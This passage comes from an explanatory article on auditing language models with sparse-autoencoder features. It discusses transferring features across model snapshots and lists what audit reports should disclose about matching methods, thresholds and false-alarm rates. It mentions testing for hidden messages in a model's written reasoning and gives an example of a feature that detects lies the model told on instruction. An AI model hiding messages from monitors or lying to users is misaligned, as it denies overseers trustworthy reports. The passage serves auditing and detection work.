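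Even this audit relied partly on transfer between versions. Anthropic tested for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning using a snapshot taken before training ended, and said it expected similar results for the final model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the company's later audit of Claude Mythos Preview used an SAE trained on a snapshot taken during that model's post-training. Two snapshots of one model are much more alike than a Llama and a Qwen model, but the drift in Gemma-2-2B is a reason to disclose even this kind of transfer.

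Outsiders can follow the same approach with an open-weight model, since they have its activations too. They can use a feature carried from another model to form a hypothesis about B, then confirm it with measurements on B and at least one method that doesn't depend on the match.

### What a report should disclose

Wu and Che recommend that audit reports state which models were in the reference panel, how the auditors wrote the prompts and selected the features, and what the interventions did, including side effects. They also want sensitive findings about national, religious or political groups to come with an explanation of the panel. When a safety claim uses a matched feature, readers also need to know:

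- the exact versions of the source model, the target model, and the dictionary or activation map
- the layer, the chat template and the tokens at which the team read the feature
- the matching method and the number of candidates the team searched
- which of the four claims the team tested on the target model, and which it assumed
- how many labelled examples of the behaviour the feature caught in the target model, and of what kind
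- the threshold and its false-alarm rate on realistic harmless prompts
- who wrote the feature's label, how they tested it, and which other audits use it

A negative result with these details might read: "The matched feature never crossed its threshold in 1,000 independent customer-service conversations. It had crossed the threshold on 31 of 40 lies that this version of the model told on instruction. The team did not test it on lies told without instruction." Readers can infer that, if the 40 lies are typical, instructed-style lies occur in at most about 0.4 percent of such conversations, and that the result gives no upper bound on how often the model lies without instruction.
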